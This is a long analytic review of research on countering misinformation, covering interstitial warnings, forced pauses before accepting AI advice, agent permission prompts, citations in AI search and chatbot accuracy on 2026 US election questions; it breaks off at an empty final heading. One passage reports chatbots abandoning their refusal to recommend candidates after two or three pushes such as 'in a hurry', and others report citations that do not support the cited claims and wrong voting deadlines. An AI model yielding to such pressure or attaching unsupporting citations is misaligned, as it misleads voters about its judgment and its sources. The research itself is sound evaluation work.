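The evidence is mixed on who would listen to corrections from an AI assistant. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), US adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. People who already accepted the scientific consensus found its answers more credible, as did younger people and those familiar with ChatGPT. The people who most need correcting may therefore be the least willing to seek it from an assistant. But in Hopkins and colleagues' experiments, the Republicans who most firmly believed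 in election fraud changed their minds the most, though they also had the most room to change. Nieman Lab also reported that the 2024 conversations worked on people who strongly distrust AI.

These findings are compatible if distrust mainly keeps people from starting or continuing a conversation, and matters less once they have read the evidence. In that case, many users may read only the assistant's first reply, so it should include the verdict and the best evidence addressing the user's own reason for believing the claim.

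A company could test this on a live assistant by randomly varying whether the first reply to a false claim contradicts it with evidence, contradicts it briefly or doesn't address it, and then asking users about the claim a month later. The follow-up would have to include people who had stopped using the assistant, because contradiction might have driven them away. The company could also record how often users rephrased the question to get a different answer. It would have to rely on users' own reports to learn what they asked rival assistants.

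## Interstitials and other forced pauses

An interstitial stops people until they click something, so it is hard to miss. In one online experiment, people visited a second source 86 percent of the time when such a screen appeared, compared with 19 percent when none did. But screens that explained the problem did no better than screens that explained almost nothing, so people may have been responding more to the extra step than to the warning. Forced pauses have also helped people reject some wrong advice from AI, though they slowed people down and annoyed them.

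### Information or inconvenience

An interstitial could work by informing people that a page may be false, so that they decide to look elsewhere, or by making the action slow and annoying enough that they take an easier route. People can use what they learned the next time they see the claim. If they are only avoiding a nuisance, they may just find the fastest way past it.

Kaiser and colleagues took their designs and methods from research on browser security warnings. In one study they cite, 79 percent of participants turned back at a phishing warning that interrupted them, compared with 13 percent for one that didn't. To see if the same holds for disinformation warnings, Kaiser and colleagues asked 40 students to look up four facts on Google, with two suggested websites for each. In two searches, one website had a warning. Half the students saw it as a notice beside the search result, and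 the other half saw it as a full-page red screen after clicking the result.

| Outcome | Notice beside the result | Interstitial |
|---|---|---|
| Students who noticed a warning | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Students who knew it was about disinformation | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Warnings after which the student turned back | 7 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Warnings after which the student visited another source | 11 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

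Seven of the students who saw the interstitial thought it was about a virus or some other harm and quickly went back without reading the text.

Students who understood a warning visited another source in 21 of 38 cases, and those who didn't in 13 of 42. Kaiser and colleagues take this as a sign that information matters. However, the comparison mixes the two designs, and most of the students who didn't understand had seen the easily missed notice. At most 4 of the 13 visits came from students who saw that notice. Among students who saw the interstitial, understanding it made no clear difference. Those who didn't understand it visited another source in at least 9 of 16 cases (56 percent), and those who did in at most 14 of 24 (58 percent).

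The online experiment, which tested this more directly, had 238 American crowdworkers use a simulated search engine and showed them some of eight interstitials. Four designs explained the problem in black text on white, and four looked threatening, with white text on red. People clicked through to the flagged page 16 percent of the time. Those who turned back had to open another source because they still needed an answer, and they could earn a bonus for getting all four answers right. Turning back therefore explains almost all of the 86 percent.

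The researchers scored how well people understood each screen, from −2 to 2. Among liberals, the least informative screen, which read "WARNING: This website is dangerous", scored −1.94 and the most informative scored 1.41. Yet 85 percent of liberals visited another source after seeing the least informative screen, and 87 percent did after the most informative. Among conservatives, the figures were 83 and 76 percent. Neither group's difference in visits was statistically significant, and more frightening screens did no better than less frightening ones.

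Kaiser and colleagues suspect that friction caused most of the effect, but they didn't test this. The most informative screens appeared only 39 and 25 times in these comparisons, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The vague screen may also have worked by scaring people. Testing a blank page with a "Continue" button would separate the effect of friction from the effects of fear and information. The studies also measured only where people went, so they don't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

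### Pauses before sharing

Meta shows users a screen before they share a debunked post. Its figures for that screen could reflect either the fact-check information or the extra step before sharing. Meta could separate the two effects by showing some users a neutral "Share this post?" screen instead.

Another kind of prompt asks people to think about accuracy without flagging any particular post. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) cites research in which such prompts improved the quality of the news people later shared. These prompts contain no verdict, so they probably help by getting people to use what they already know. If so, they would be less useful against a false story that looks plausible to a careful reader.

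Covering a post seems to help mainly by making the warning hard to miss. That would explain why covering posts added little in Grady and colleagues' survey, where everyone had to look at each headline.

### When interruptions become routine

People have to respond to an interstitial, whereas they can stop noticing a permanent notice. But with practice, they can respond to an interstitial without reading it. In Kaiser and colleagues' laboratory study, one student expected to turn the warnings off in the settings if they appeared often. Seven others distrusted the warnings because of past false alarms or overly strict filters at places such as schools.

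The best evidence on frequent interruptions in AI tools comes from agents, assistants that carry out tasks such as editing files. Many require the user's approval before each action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when in a hurry.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. Incident reports leave out the times when automatic approval caused no trouble, so these numbers don't measure how risky it is. But they do show that when an agent asks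 too often, users may turn off the prompts entirely and lose their protection against a harmful action.

### Checking a chatbot's answer

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a checking step makes people more sceptical of an assistant. They told 477 people that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and got a wrong answer, for instance that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The answers were either more or less conversational, and each style came with one of four options for checking:

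- no way to check
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people had to click to check the answer before going on
- the same kind of button, but optional

The study had eight groups of about 60 people each. People found the chatbot's wrong answers more credible when it was more conversational. The study's explanation is that a chatty style makes people less likely to see the assistant as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment.

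McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

Some of the people who chose to click may already have been doubtful, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more likely to verify AI search results if they were sceptical of them, but not if they were given cues to verify. The required button largely avoids this problem, because everyone in that group had to click. But all the answers in Liao and Sundar's experiment were wrong, so it can't show whether a checking step would also make people doubt correct answers. Each person also asked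 only one question, so clicking had no time to become a habit.

### Making people think before they accept advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 participants to look at pictures of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or ask for the advice.

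When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 percent of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48 percent of the time with a forced step. On these questions, people picked correctly 8 percent of the time with immediate advice, 27 percent with a forced step, and 49 percent with no AI. The three forced steps didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which works best.

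Over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient about equally often, 56 percent of the time without a forced step and 57 percent with one. These averages imply that people did slightly worse when the AI was right:

correct picks when the AI was right = (correct picks overall − 0.25 × correct picks when it was wrong) / 0.75

That gives about 72 percent without a forced step and 67 percent with one. The five-point drop could be chance, but thinking harder could plausibly also lead people to reject some good advice. If the drop is real and the AI is right 95 percent of the time, forced steps would lower the overall share of correct picks by almost four points (0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 5 = −3.8).

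People also rated the system as more complex with a forced step (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 without one), but there was no significant drop in their trust in it or their wish to use it often. The improvement on wrong advice came mostly from people who enjoy effortful thinking, and they also liked the forced steps less.

The task people do during a pause may also matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before accepting the work, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who considered changes, but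 no group differed significantly from people who had no questions to answer. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, so a developer choosing between the two by user ratings would pick the less effective one.

### Where a pause could go in a chat

A pause before the answer gives the user a chance to think independently. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, added a second click before people could see a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The extra click appeared only in subjects where the person had scored higher on a short quiz than the model was expected to. Among the 100 participants, those with the extra click looked at the model's answers less often than those without it, with no significant change in accuracy. They also looked less often in biology, where nobody had to click twice. The second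 button reminded people that they had outscored the model, so this experiment can't separate the effect of information from the effect of friction either.

Simply delaying the answer could backfire. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people rated answers that took 2 seconds as less thoughtful and less useful than those that took 9 or 20 seconds. A user who takes the delay as a sign of careful work may trust a wrong answer more.

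Asking users to try the task first avoids that problem but takes longer. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that when people had plenty of time, working alone before using a model best preserved essay quality. Under time pressure, people who could use the model from the start wrote the best essays. A compulsory first attempt may therefore suit users with time to spare better than those close to a deadline.

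Chen and Gero tested six such designs with 24 people who wrote short paragraphs. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with an ordinary chatbot. When people had to write prompts of at least 20 words and got back only about half as much text, it took more than twice as long. All six designs increased workload and frustration, and all took longer on average than writing without AI. One participant got around the 20-word rule by adding strings of repeated letters. The designs made people feel that the writing was more their own, but the study didn't test whether they caught more errors.

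The case for a pause is stronger before an action, because some actions are hard to undo. An assistant about to send a payment can show the amount and the recipient, which gives the user something specific to check. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether the user could reverse the action, and that the actions hardest to reverse require extra confirmation.

The third place for a pause is when the user copies text out of the chat, which is the closest match to a prompt before sharing. Two of Chen and Gero's designs made copying difficult, for example by hiding the answer again after 15 seconds. One participant wrote the paragraph without the model's text, but another called having to reveal the answer again "a waste of time". Retyping a false claim also doesn't correct it. A pop-up listing the claims that the assistant couldn't confirm might be more useful, though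 none of these experiments tried one. It would have to be selective, since people also copy text for trivial reasons, such as moving a corrected sentence back into an email.

### How often to interrupt

Pausing at every doubtful answer would interrupt people far too often. Take the earlier example of an assistant whose sentences are true 90 percent of the time and which marks 95 sentences in every 1,000. If each answer has ten sentences and the marks fall independently, the share of answers with at least one mark is:

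1 − (1 − 0.095)¹⁰ = 0.63

The assistant that is right 99 percent of the time and marks 55 sentences in 1,000 would still force a pause in 43 percent of its answers. Only about one in nine of those answers would contain a marked error, so users would soon learn that most pauses are false alarms.

The experiments don't show how often an assistant should force a pause, because none of them varied the frequency of pauses and followed people for weeks. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small fraction of cases where it should substantially improve the decision. A company could test different frequencies by pausing 1, 5 or 20 percent of answers for different users, then measuring how often each group accepted known errors after a month.

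Even without habituation, frequent pauses take up a lot of time. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5 percent of the time, and a 30-second wait stops people from accepting 16 of every 100 wrong answers, as the fall from 64 to 48 percent suggests. Preventing one accepted error then takes 125 pauses, or just over an hour of waiting. That is too long to wait to avoid a wrong film date, but it may be worth it to avoid a payment to the wrong account.

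## Information panels, source ratings and citations

Information panels and source ratings have had small or undetectable effects on what people believe and read, partly because few people follow the links. Links beside an AI answer make people trust it slightly more, and in a large experiment a broken or irrelevant link did little to reduce that trust. An assistant uses citations to support its own sentences, so when the cited page doesn't support the sentence, the link works like a "TRUE" label on a claim that nobody checked. Misplaced trust in AI answers could mislead voters, for example. In one test shortly before the US midterms of November 2026, 14 percent of AI answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

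### Panels beside posts

An information panel gives background without a verdict, so readers have to work out whether the claim beside it is false. In *Misinformation Warnings* (2022), Sharevski and colleagues showed 319 people accurate and misleading tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. A screen covering a misleading tweet made people think it less accurate, but a tag beneath the tweet did not. The tag was easier to overlook, so the result may reflect the tag's position as much as its content.

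Context seems to work better when it addresses the claim directly. *In Related News, That Was Wrong* (Bode and Vraga, 2015) tested the effect of putting related stories under a Facebook post that falsely linked genetically modified food to illness. Stories that debunked the claim reduced belief in it, though the same approach had no clear effect on the belief that vaccines cause autism. But a debunking story contains a verdict even if the platform doesn't state one, so the experiment is weak evidence that a neutral panel with an encyclopaedia entry would reduce false beliefs.

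Most people who see a panel don't open its link. In April 2020, Facebook said it had directed more than 2 billion people to health authorities' information about COVID-19, and that more than 350 million, or roughly one in six, had clicked through. People badly wanted information at the time, and Facebook was using prominent pop-ups. A panel under an ordinary video probably gets a smaller share of people to click, so most of its effect has to come from the sentence or two they can read without clicking.

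### Ratings of whole websites

A source rating judges the publisher instead of the individual claim. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, offers a browser extension that puts a shield icon beside links in search results and social media feeds. The icon is green for sites that meet NewsGuard's basic standards and red for sites that don't.

Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested the extension in people's own browsers and published the results in 2022 as *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*. They surveyed 3,337 Americans and tracked the browsing of 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites. They also ruled out even small effects on belief in popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

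One likely reason the ratings had no detectable effect on browsing overall is that most people rarely visit unreliable sites. If 2 percent of someone's news visits go to such sites, a rating that prevented half of those visits would lower that share by only one percentage point. Heavy readers of unreliable news have more room to change, and their news diets improved meaningfully. Aslett and colleagues called this evidence suggestive, and it comes from a small part of the 968 people they tracked.

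Ratings may have left beliefs unchanged because people also hear false claims from friends, politicians and television, without any rating attached. An assistant could show a rating beside every source it cites, but because it also chooses those sources, a user who saw a red shield would reasonably ask why it had relied on that site.

### Links in AI search answers

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested several ways of presenting AI search answers on 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Each person read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text of each answer was the same for everyone. Some people saw it plain, while others saw it with reference links, with coloured highlighting to show uncertainty, after an explanation of how AI search works, or in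 the format of an ordinary search result.

Participants rated how much they trusted each answer and how willing they were to share it with a friend, both on seven-point scales. The table shows how these ratings differed from those for the plain AI answer.

| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01, not significant | +0.01, not significant |
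| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

These effects are small. Trust ratings in the group with links had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so the effect of links on trust corresponds to a *d* of about 0.07. The main analysis also treats each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In a stricter check that repeatedly reshuffled the group assignments, the effect of links on trust was still significant (*p* = 0.03), but the higher trust in ordinary search results was not (*p* = 0.27).

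To see whether people noticed bad links, the researchers replaced one link in some answers with one that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.03. A bad link therefore removed at most about half of the trust that links had added, and possibly none. People who saw links spent about six more seconds on each answer and made roughly one extra click for every three answers.

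However, the answer's text and its other links were unchanged, so people weren't necessarily wrong to trust it as much as before. More worryingly, Google's answer on how governments fight inflation happened to include policies for fighting deflation and cite an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust in this answer, even though the article's title was a clue that the answer was wrong.

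The explanation, adapted from Google's account of the benefits and limits of AI search, made no difference on average. But it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, without giving them any way to judge a particular answer.

Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence shown is high or low, but their data don't fully support this. Nobody saw high-confidence highlighting on its own. Some answers had green marks on well-supported claims and orange marks on doubtful ones, while others had only the orange marks. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone. If both versions appeared equally often, the average effect of −0.157 splits as follows:

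orange only = −0.157 − (0.338 / 2) = −0.326

green and orange = −0.157 + (0.338 / 2) = +0.012

On this estimate, nearly all of the fall came from answers with only orange marks. The researchers used those marks for claims on which they found conflicting evidence, so some loss of trust may have been justified. The experiment can't show whether it was, because it measured trust and sharing intentions, not whether people could tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

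Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, came closer to testing that. They showed people pairs of answers, one of which drew on better sources or covered the topic more fully, and asked which they trusted more. People then saw truthful notes on both answers and chose again. The notes might include the passages supporting a good answer, or a statement that a weak one had "no traceable origin".

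People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and 165 with them. Honest information about sources can therefore help, at least when the weak answer includes an open statement that it has none. But only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60 percent of the data. Participants also answered the same question twice in a row, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Participants often dismissed sources on matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

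### What a citation tells the reader

A platform's information panel directs viewers from content that the platform didn't write to another source. A viewer who ignores the panel under a moon-landing hoax video learns nothing from it, but has little reason to find the hoax more credible. An assistant's citation also links to another page, but placing it beside a sentence implies that the page supports the sentence, even to a reader who never opens the link.

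How much a link should raise belief depends on how often true and false sentences carry one:

multiplier for a linked sentence = share of true sentences with a link / share of false sentences with a link

If an assistant adds links to 90 percent of its true sentences and 90 percent of its false ones, the multiplier is 1 and the links are no evidence of accuracy. Suppose the assistant instead compares each sentence with the cited page and removes links that don't support the sentence. If 85 percent of true sentences and 20 percent of false ones then have links, the multiplier is 4.25. A sentence that started with a 90 percent chance of being true now has a 97 percent chance if it is linked and about a 63 percent chance if it isn't, so a missing link is a useful warning.

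AI assistants' citations have often failed to support the claims they accompany. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four AI search tools and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. About a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. A study commissioned by the *New York Times* found that 37 to 56 percent of answers from Google's AI Overviews were not backed up by their sources, depending on the model. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites the *Times* study's figures and notes that they come from general questions, not election ones.

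A sentence can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it. A sentence can also match its source perfectly and be false because the source is out of date, so removing unsupported links would solve only part of the problem.

Readers rarely catch either kind of error, because they rarely open the linked sources. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. Checking the links is therefore mostly up to the company that runs the assistant.

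### What assistants told voters in 2026

Election rules are a hard test for citations because they differ between states and change often. A voter who trusts the wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote.

Companies handled election questions differently in 2026. Claude showed a banner that sent people with these questions to TurboVote, as it had in 2024. States United found that around 2 February, Google began replacing its AI summaries with lists of links for many election questions. ChatGPT kept answering in prose, and in States United's tests it mentioned the state's official election website in 39 percent of its answers. Google's summaries had done so in 56 percent.

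McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step.

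The error rate depended more on the assistant than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers collected part of their data through an API, the interface for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", apparently NPR's own test of whether chatbots would recommend candidates.

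Other tests found very different error rates. For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and reported the results in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a test by Forum AI that covered other news topics as well as elections.

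| Test | Date | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| States United, ChatGPT and Google | September–October 2025 | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| States United, ChatGPT and Google | January–February 2026 | 0% |
| Forum AI, four chatbots | Published May 2026 | Nearly 36% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, six models | June 2026 | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| Innovating for the Public Good, seven products | October 2026 | 13.9% |

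The questions differed between the studies, so the table doesn't show that assistants got worse during 2026. States United asked basic questions, such as when the general election was. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states for their recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and asked about details such as how to fix a rejected signature. They also tested five of the six models through an API, so voters using the ordinary apps may have seen different answers.

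In June, another 16 percent of the English answers were correct but left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. In Spanish, 55 percent of answers were both accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent in English.

The number and type of citations did not predict accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the two most accurate models in English, with 89 and 84 percent of answers accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 cited the fewest sources (867) and Gemini the most (2,648), and government sites made up 95 percent of GPT-5.5's sources and 38 percent of Gemini's. A voter would have learned little about which model to trust by counting links or looking for official addresses.

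However, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models had probably not searched the web in these cases. The absence of citations may therefore be a more useful signal than their presence, although few users are likely to know this.

An answer can be wrong even if its source is real, as one question about Arizona shows. The researchers asked how long voters have to confirm their identity if officials can't verify the signature on their ballot. Every model except Gemini gave the deadline as five business days after the election, which was the rule under an earlier version of state law. For 2026 the deadline was five calendar days. An assistant could cite an outdated official page, and a voter who clicked the link would find the same mistake.

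### When a link should replace the answer

An assistant can give only a link to an official source, which avoids stating anything false but leaves the user to find the answer. Let *p* be the chance that an answer would mislead the user, and *c* the share of users who would find the right information through the link alone. Let *H* be how harmful it is to mislead someone compared with leaving them without an answer. The link alone is better when:

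*p* × *H* > 1 − *c*

Suppose 60 percent of users would find what they need through the link. At the 5.9 percent rate of misleading answers in October, giving only a link is better if misleading a voter is at least 6.8 times (0.4 / 0.059) as bad as leaving them without an answer. That ratio is plausible for a registration deadline, because someone who knows they don't have the answer can keep looking, but less plausible for a general question about how mail voting works.

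For the Arizona signature question, 7 of 12 answers were wrong or outdated. The threshold for *H* then falls to about 0.7, so linking to the official page is better even if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. This assumes that the page is up to date and that nobody would check the assistant's answer against it.

Whether an assistant links to an official source should therefore depend on the question. A link is useful for finding a polling place, which nobody can name without the voter's address. ChatGPT mentioned the state election site in 88 percent of its answers to that question, compared with 34 percent for the others. A link also helps with lists of candidates while people are still entering the race. In States United's test, ChatGPT's list of candidates for governor was incomplete 89 percent of the time, and official filing records would have supplied the missing names. A recent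 change in the law is another reason to link, if the assistant can detect it.

For many other questions, an assistant that gave only a link would be much less useful. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to use either a chatbot with access to the official guide to the state's November 2024 referendums or a traditional digital guide. The chatbot improved people's ability to answer in-depth questions. The chatbot is a specialised tool with a reliable source, so this result doesn't justify every answer from a general assistant. But it suggests that people can learn more from an answer based on an official document than from searching the document themselves.

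A link also has to be easy to use. When Google dropped its summaries, the average number of links per response rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but there was no longer any text identifying the official site. A single labelled link to the state's election office would probably help more people than a list of ten. Claude's banner does something similar, and it still works when the answer is wrong because it sits outside the answer. But it doesn't correct the answer, and a voter who has just read a confidently stated date has little reason to click.

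Questions about whom to vote for differ because no official source can answer them. In NPR's test, five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates to three invented New York voters. After two or three prompts, including a claim that the voter was "in a hurry", four of the five gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. When a chatbot drops its refusal so easily, users may think it gave them the list as a considered exception.

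When an assistant does answer a question about procedure, it can put the doubt and the source in the same sentence as the claim: "The deadline is five calendar days after the election, but the rule changed recently, so confirm it with your county." De la Fuente and colleagues recommend such wording because the models often gave definite answers where the rule was conditional or new. Unlike a bare citation, this wording gives the user a specific reason to open the link.

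## Who issues the verdict

People respond to a warning much the same way whether it comes from fact-checkers, other users, the platform or an AI tool. A warning's accuracy matters more than its source, because people also follow AI verdicts that are wrong. In 2026 tests, assistants debunked most false claims that fact-checkers had already covered, but they made many mistakes about new pictures and videos. When an assistant judges its own sentences, the fault that caused an error can also stop it from flagging that error.

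### The same warning from four issuers

In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), Horne showed 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter eight posts each, half of them false. One group saw no labels. The other four groups saw a warning on every false post, from the platform in one group and from other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool in the others. Participants rated how much they trusted each post and how likely they were to share it, and Horne put the answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

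| Issuer of the warning | Fall in trust in false posts | Fall in willingness to share them |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.144 | 0.064 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Other users | 0.111 | 0.044, not significant |
| Platform | 0.100 | 0.069 |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, no issuer differed significantly from any other on either measure. People who saw no warnings were already very reluctant to share the posts, so warnings could reduce sharing only a little.

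The issuer mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. Horne scored trust in the news from −6 to 6 and added up each person's trust in the four false posts, which gave a total between −4 and 4. In the regression results, the labels changed that total by:

fact-checker label: −0.56 − 0.085 × trust in the news

AI label: −0.60 − 0.010 × trust in the news

For someone who scores −4 on trust in the news, a fact-checker's label lowers the total by 0.22 and an AI label lowers it by 0.56. For someone who scores +4, a fact-checker's label lowers it by 0.90 and an AI label by 0.64, but Horne found no significant difference between issuers among people who trusted the news. An AI label might therefore influence some of the people whom fact-checkers' labels influence least. But Horne ran the survey in May 2023 and described the issuer only as an AI tool. People who have since seen assistants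 make mistakes, or who dislike a particular AI company, may react differently.

Earlier studies ranked the issuers differently. Yaqub and colleagues (2020) found that fact-checkers' labels discouraged sharing the most and AI labels the least. Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019) found that people trusted warnings from fact-checkers more than those from machines. Jia and colleagues (2022) found that labels from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms lowered liberals' belief in false information equally.

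Horne points out that these studies measured different things, and most covered only politics or COVID-19. In Horne's own data, trust and sharing were only weakly correlated (0.3), so an issuer could do well on one and badly on the other. Chance is also a likely reason for the conflicting rankings. The gap in trust between the AI and fact-checker labels was 0.023, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.06. With differences this small, two sound studies could easily rank the same issuers in opposite orders.

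People's trust in a crowd depends partly on how it reaches its verdict. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes a study in which Martel and colleagues asked Americans about different kinds of moderators. Democrats and Republicans both preferred experts to ordinary people, but they considered a jury of ordinary people at least as trustworthy as experts if it was large and politically balanced and had discussed the case. Community notes meet only part of this standard, because the raters don't discuss the notes with each other. In Drolsbach and colleagues' experiment, however, the explanation in a note mattered more than the crowd behind it.

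### Assistants as judges of other people's claims

In an early test of an assistant in this role, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5. On average, the verdicts did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. They lowered belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false and raised belief in false headlines that it was unsure about.

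*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) notes that ChatGPT had recognised only 15 percent of the true headlines as true, but reports much better results with GPT-5.1. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot searched the web, began its reply with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", and cited fact-checking sites where it could. The table shows how trust changed.

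| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a right one did good. The benefit therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose it is right about 90 percent of headlines and wrong about the rest. With the first experiment's figures, the average changes in trust are:

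true headlines: 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 = +0.74

false headlines: −0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.45 = −0.66

The gap between true and false headlines then widens by 1.4 points. If the chatbot instead recognised only 15 percent of true headlines and called the rest unverifiable, trust in true headlines would fall by about 0.4 points (0.15 × 0.93 − 0.85 × 0.63). That would cancel much of the benefit of reducing trust in false headlines, which may be why DeVerna and colleagues found no improvement on average. The calculation is rough because "Unverifiable" slightly raised trust in true headlines in the second experiment.

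He and colleagues suggest three other reasons for the different results. In the older study, ChatGPT had no web search or special setup for fact-checking, the headlines varied widely in age, and participants saw screenshots instead of talking to a chatbot. Web search may also explain why "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, whereas ChatGPT's uncertainty had raised belief in them. If an assistant searches for a dramatic event and finds no confirmation, that is some evidence that the event didn't happen. An assistant without search may be unsure only because the event is recent.

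The new experiments probably overstate the benefit somewhat. They had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, and some people may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers expected it. The second rating also came straight after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the change lasted.

### Assistants that lean left or right

These experiments used two versions of the chatbot, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Each had instructions to reflect views from its side and searched outlets with the same leaning. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second. Most could tell which way each version leaned, but when the verdicts were correct, both versions shifted trust in the appropriate direction among liberals and conservatives.

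Politics made a difference mainly for true headlines that suited the other side. The researchers measured how far each person stood from the chatbot and from the headline on a seven-point political scale. In the first experiment, each extra point of distance from the chatbot changed the gain in trust in a true headline by:

0.099 − 0.051 × distance from the headline

If a headline is four points away from the reader's politics, a chatbot that is also four points away would raise trust by about 0.4 points less than one that shares the reader's politics, or about 0.1 less for each point of distance. In a direct comparison, though, the only significant difference was between chatbots that seemed distant and those that seemed moderately distant. There was no such pattern for false headlines. This is encouraging, because people seem willing to accept that a story is false even from a chatbot they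 see as politically distant.

The parties differed more in how much they trusted true stories that had needed a fact-check. Conservatives trusted these stories less than liberals did, both before and after a correct verdict. He et al. suggest that part of the reason may be distrust of sites such as Snopes, which the chatbot often cited.

When people could choose, 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning version correctly labelled 80 to 86 percent of true headlines, compared with 88 to 91 percent for the left-leaning one. Choosing an assistant for its politics could therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, although the difference here depended partly on which outlets the researchers let each version search.

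### How accurate the verdicts are

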